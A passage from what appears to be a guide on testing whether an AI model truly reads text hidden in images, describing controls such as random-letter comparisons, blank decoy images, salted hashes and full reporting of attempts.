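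A tester can also measure how much the context helps by comparing word messages with random letters. Seven random capital letters allow about 8 billion messages, almost as many as three words from the list. If a model reads 24 of 30 word messages but only 10 of 30 letter strings, in the same carrier and at the same letter size, it probably relies heavily on its knowledge of words. Its correct word readings would still stand, but there would be reason to doubt it on names, passwords and licence plates.

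### A minimum version for a single post

For one post, two images are enough to rule out the most common mistakes.

1. Let a program draw three words and make two images, one with the words and one without them. Give the files neutral names.
2. Post a salted hash of the words, along with the model, its settings and the prompt.
3. Send each image once, in a new session, with the same neutral prompt and with web search and memory off.
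4. Post both answers, both files, the words, the salt and the logs, whatever the outcome, and say how many attempts came before.

A friend can replace the hash by making the images and keeping the words secret until the answers are recorded. Readers then have to trust the friend, but that seems fine for a casual post.

An exact answer to the first image would rule out a lucky guess, a default phrase and the decoy. The second image is a weaker check, because a model that invents messages for half of all blanks would still pass half the time. Neither image gives a useful estimate of how often the model succeeds.

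For the grid that produced "FOUR SAYS YO", this would have meant typing three random words instead of a phrase containing the poster's name, and making a second grid with the text box empty. The second grid might have taken Sol another 40 minutes, but nobody would have had to wonder whether Sol had guessed the name.
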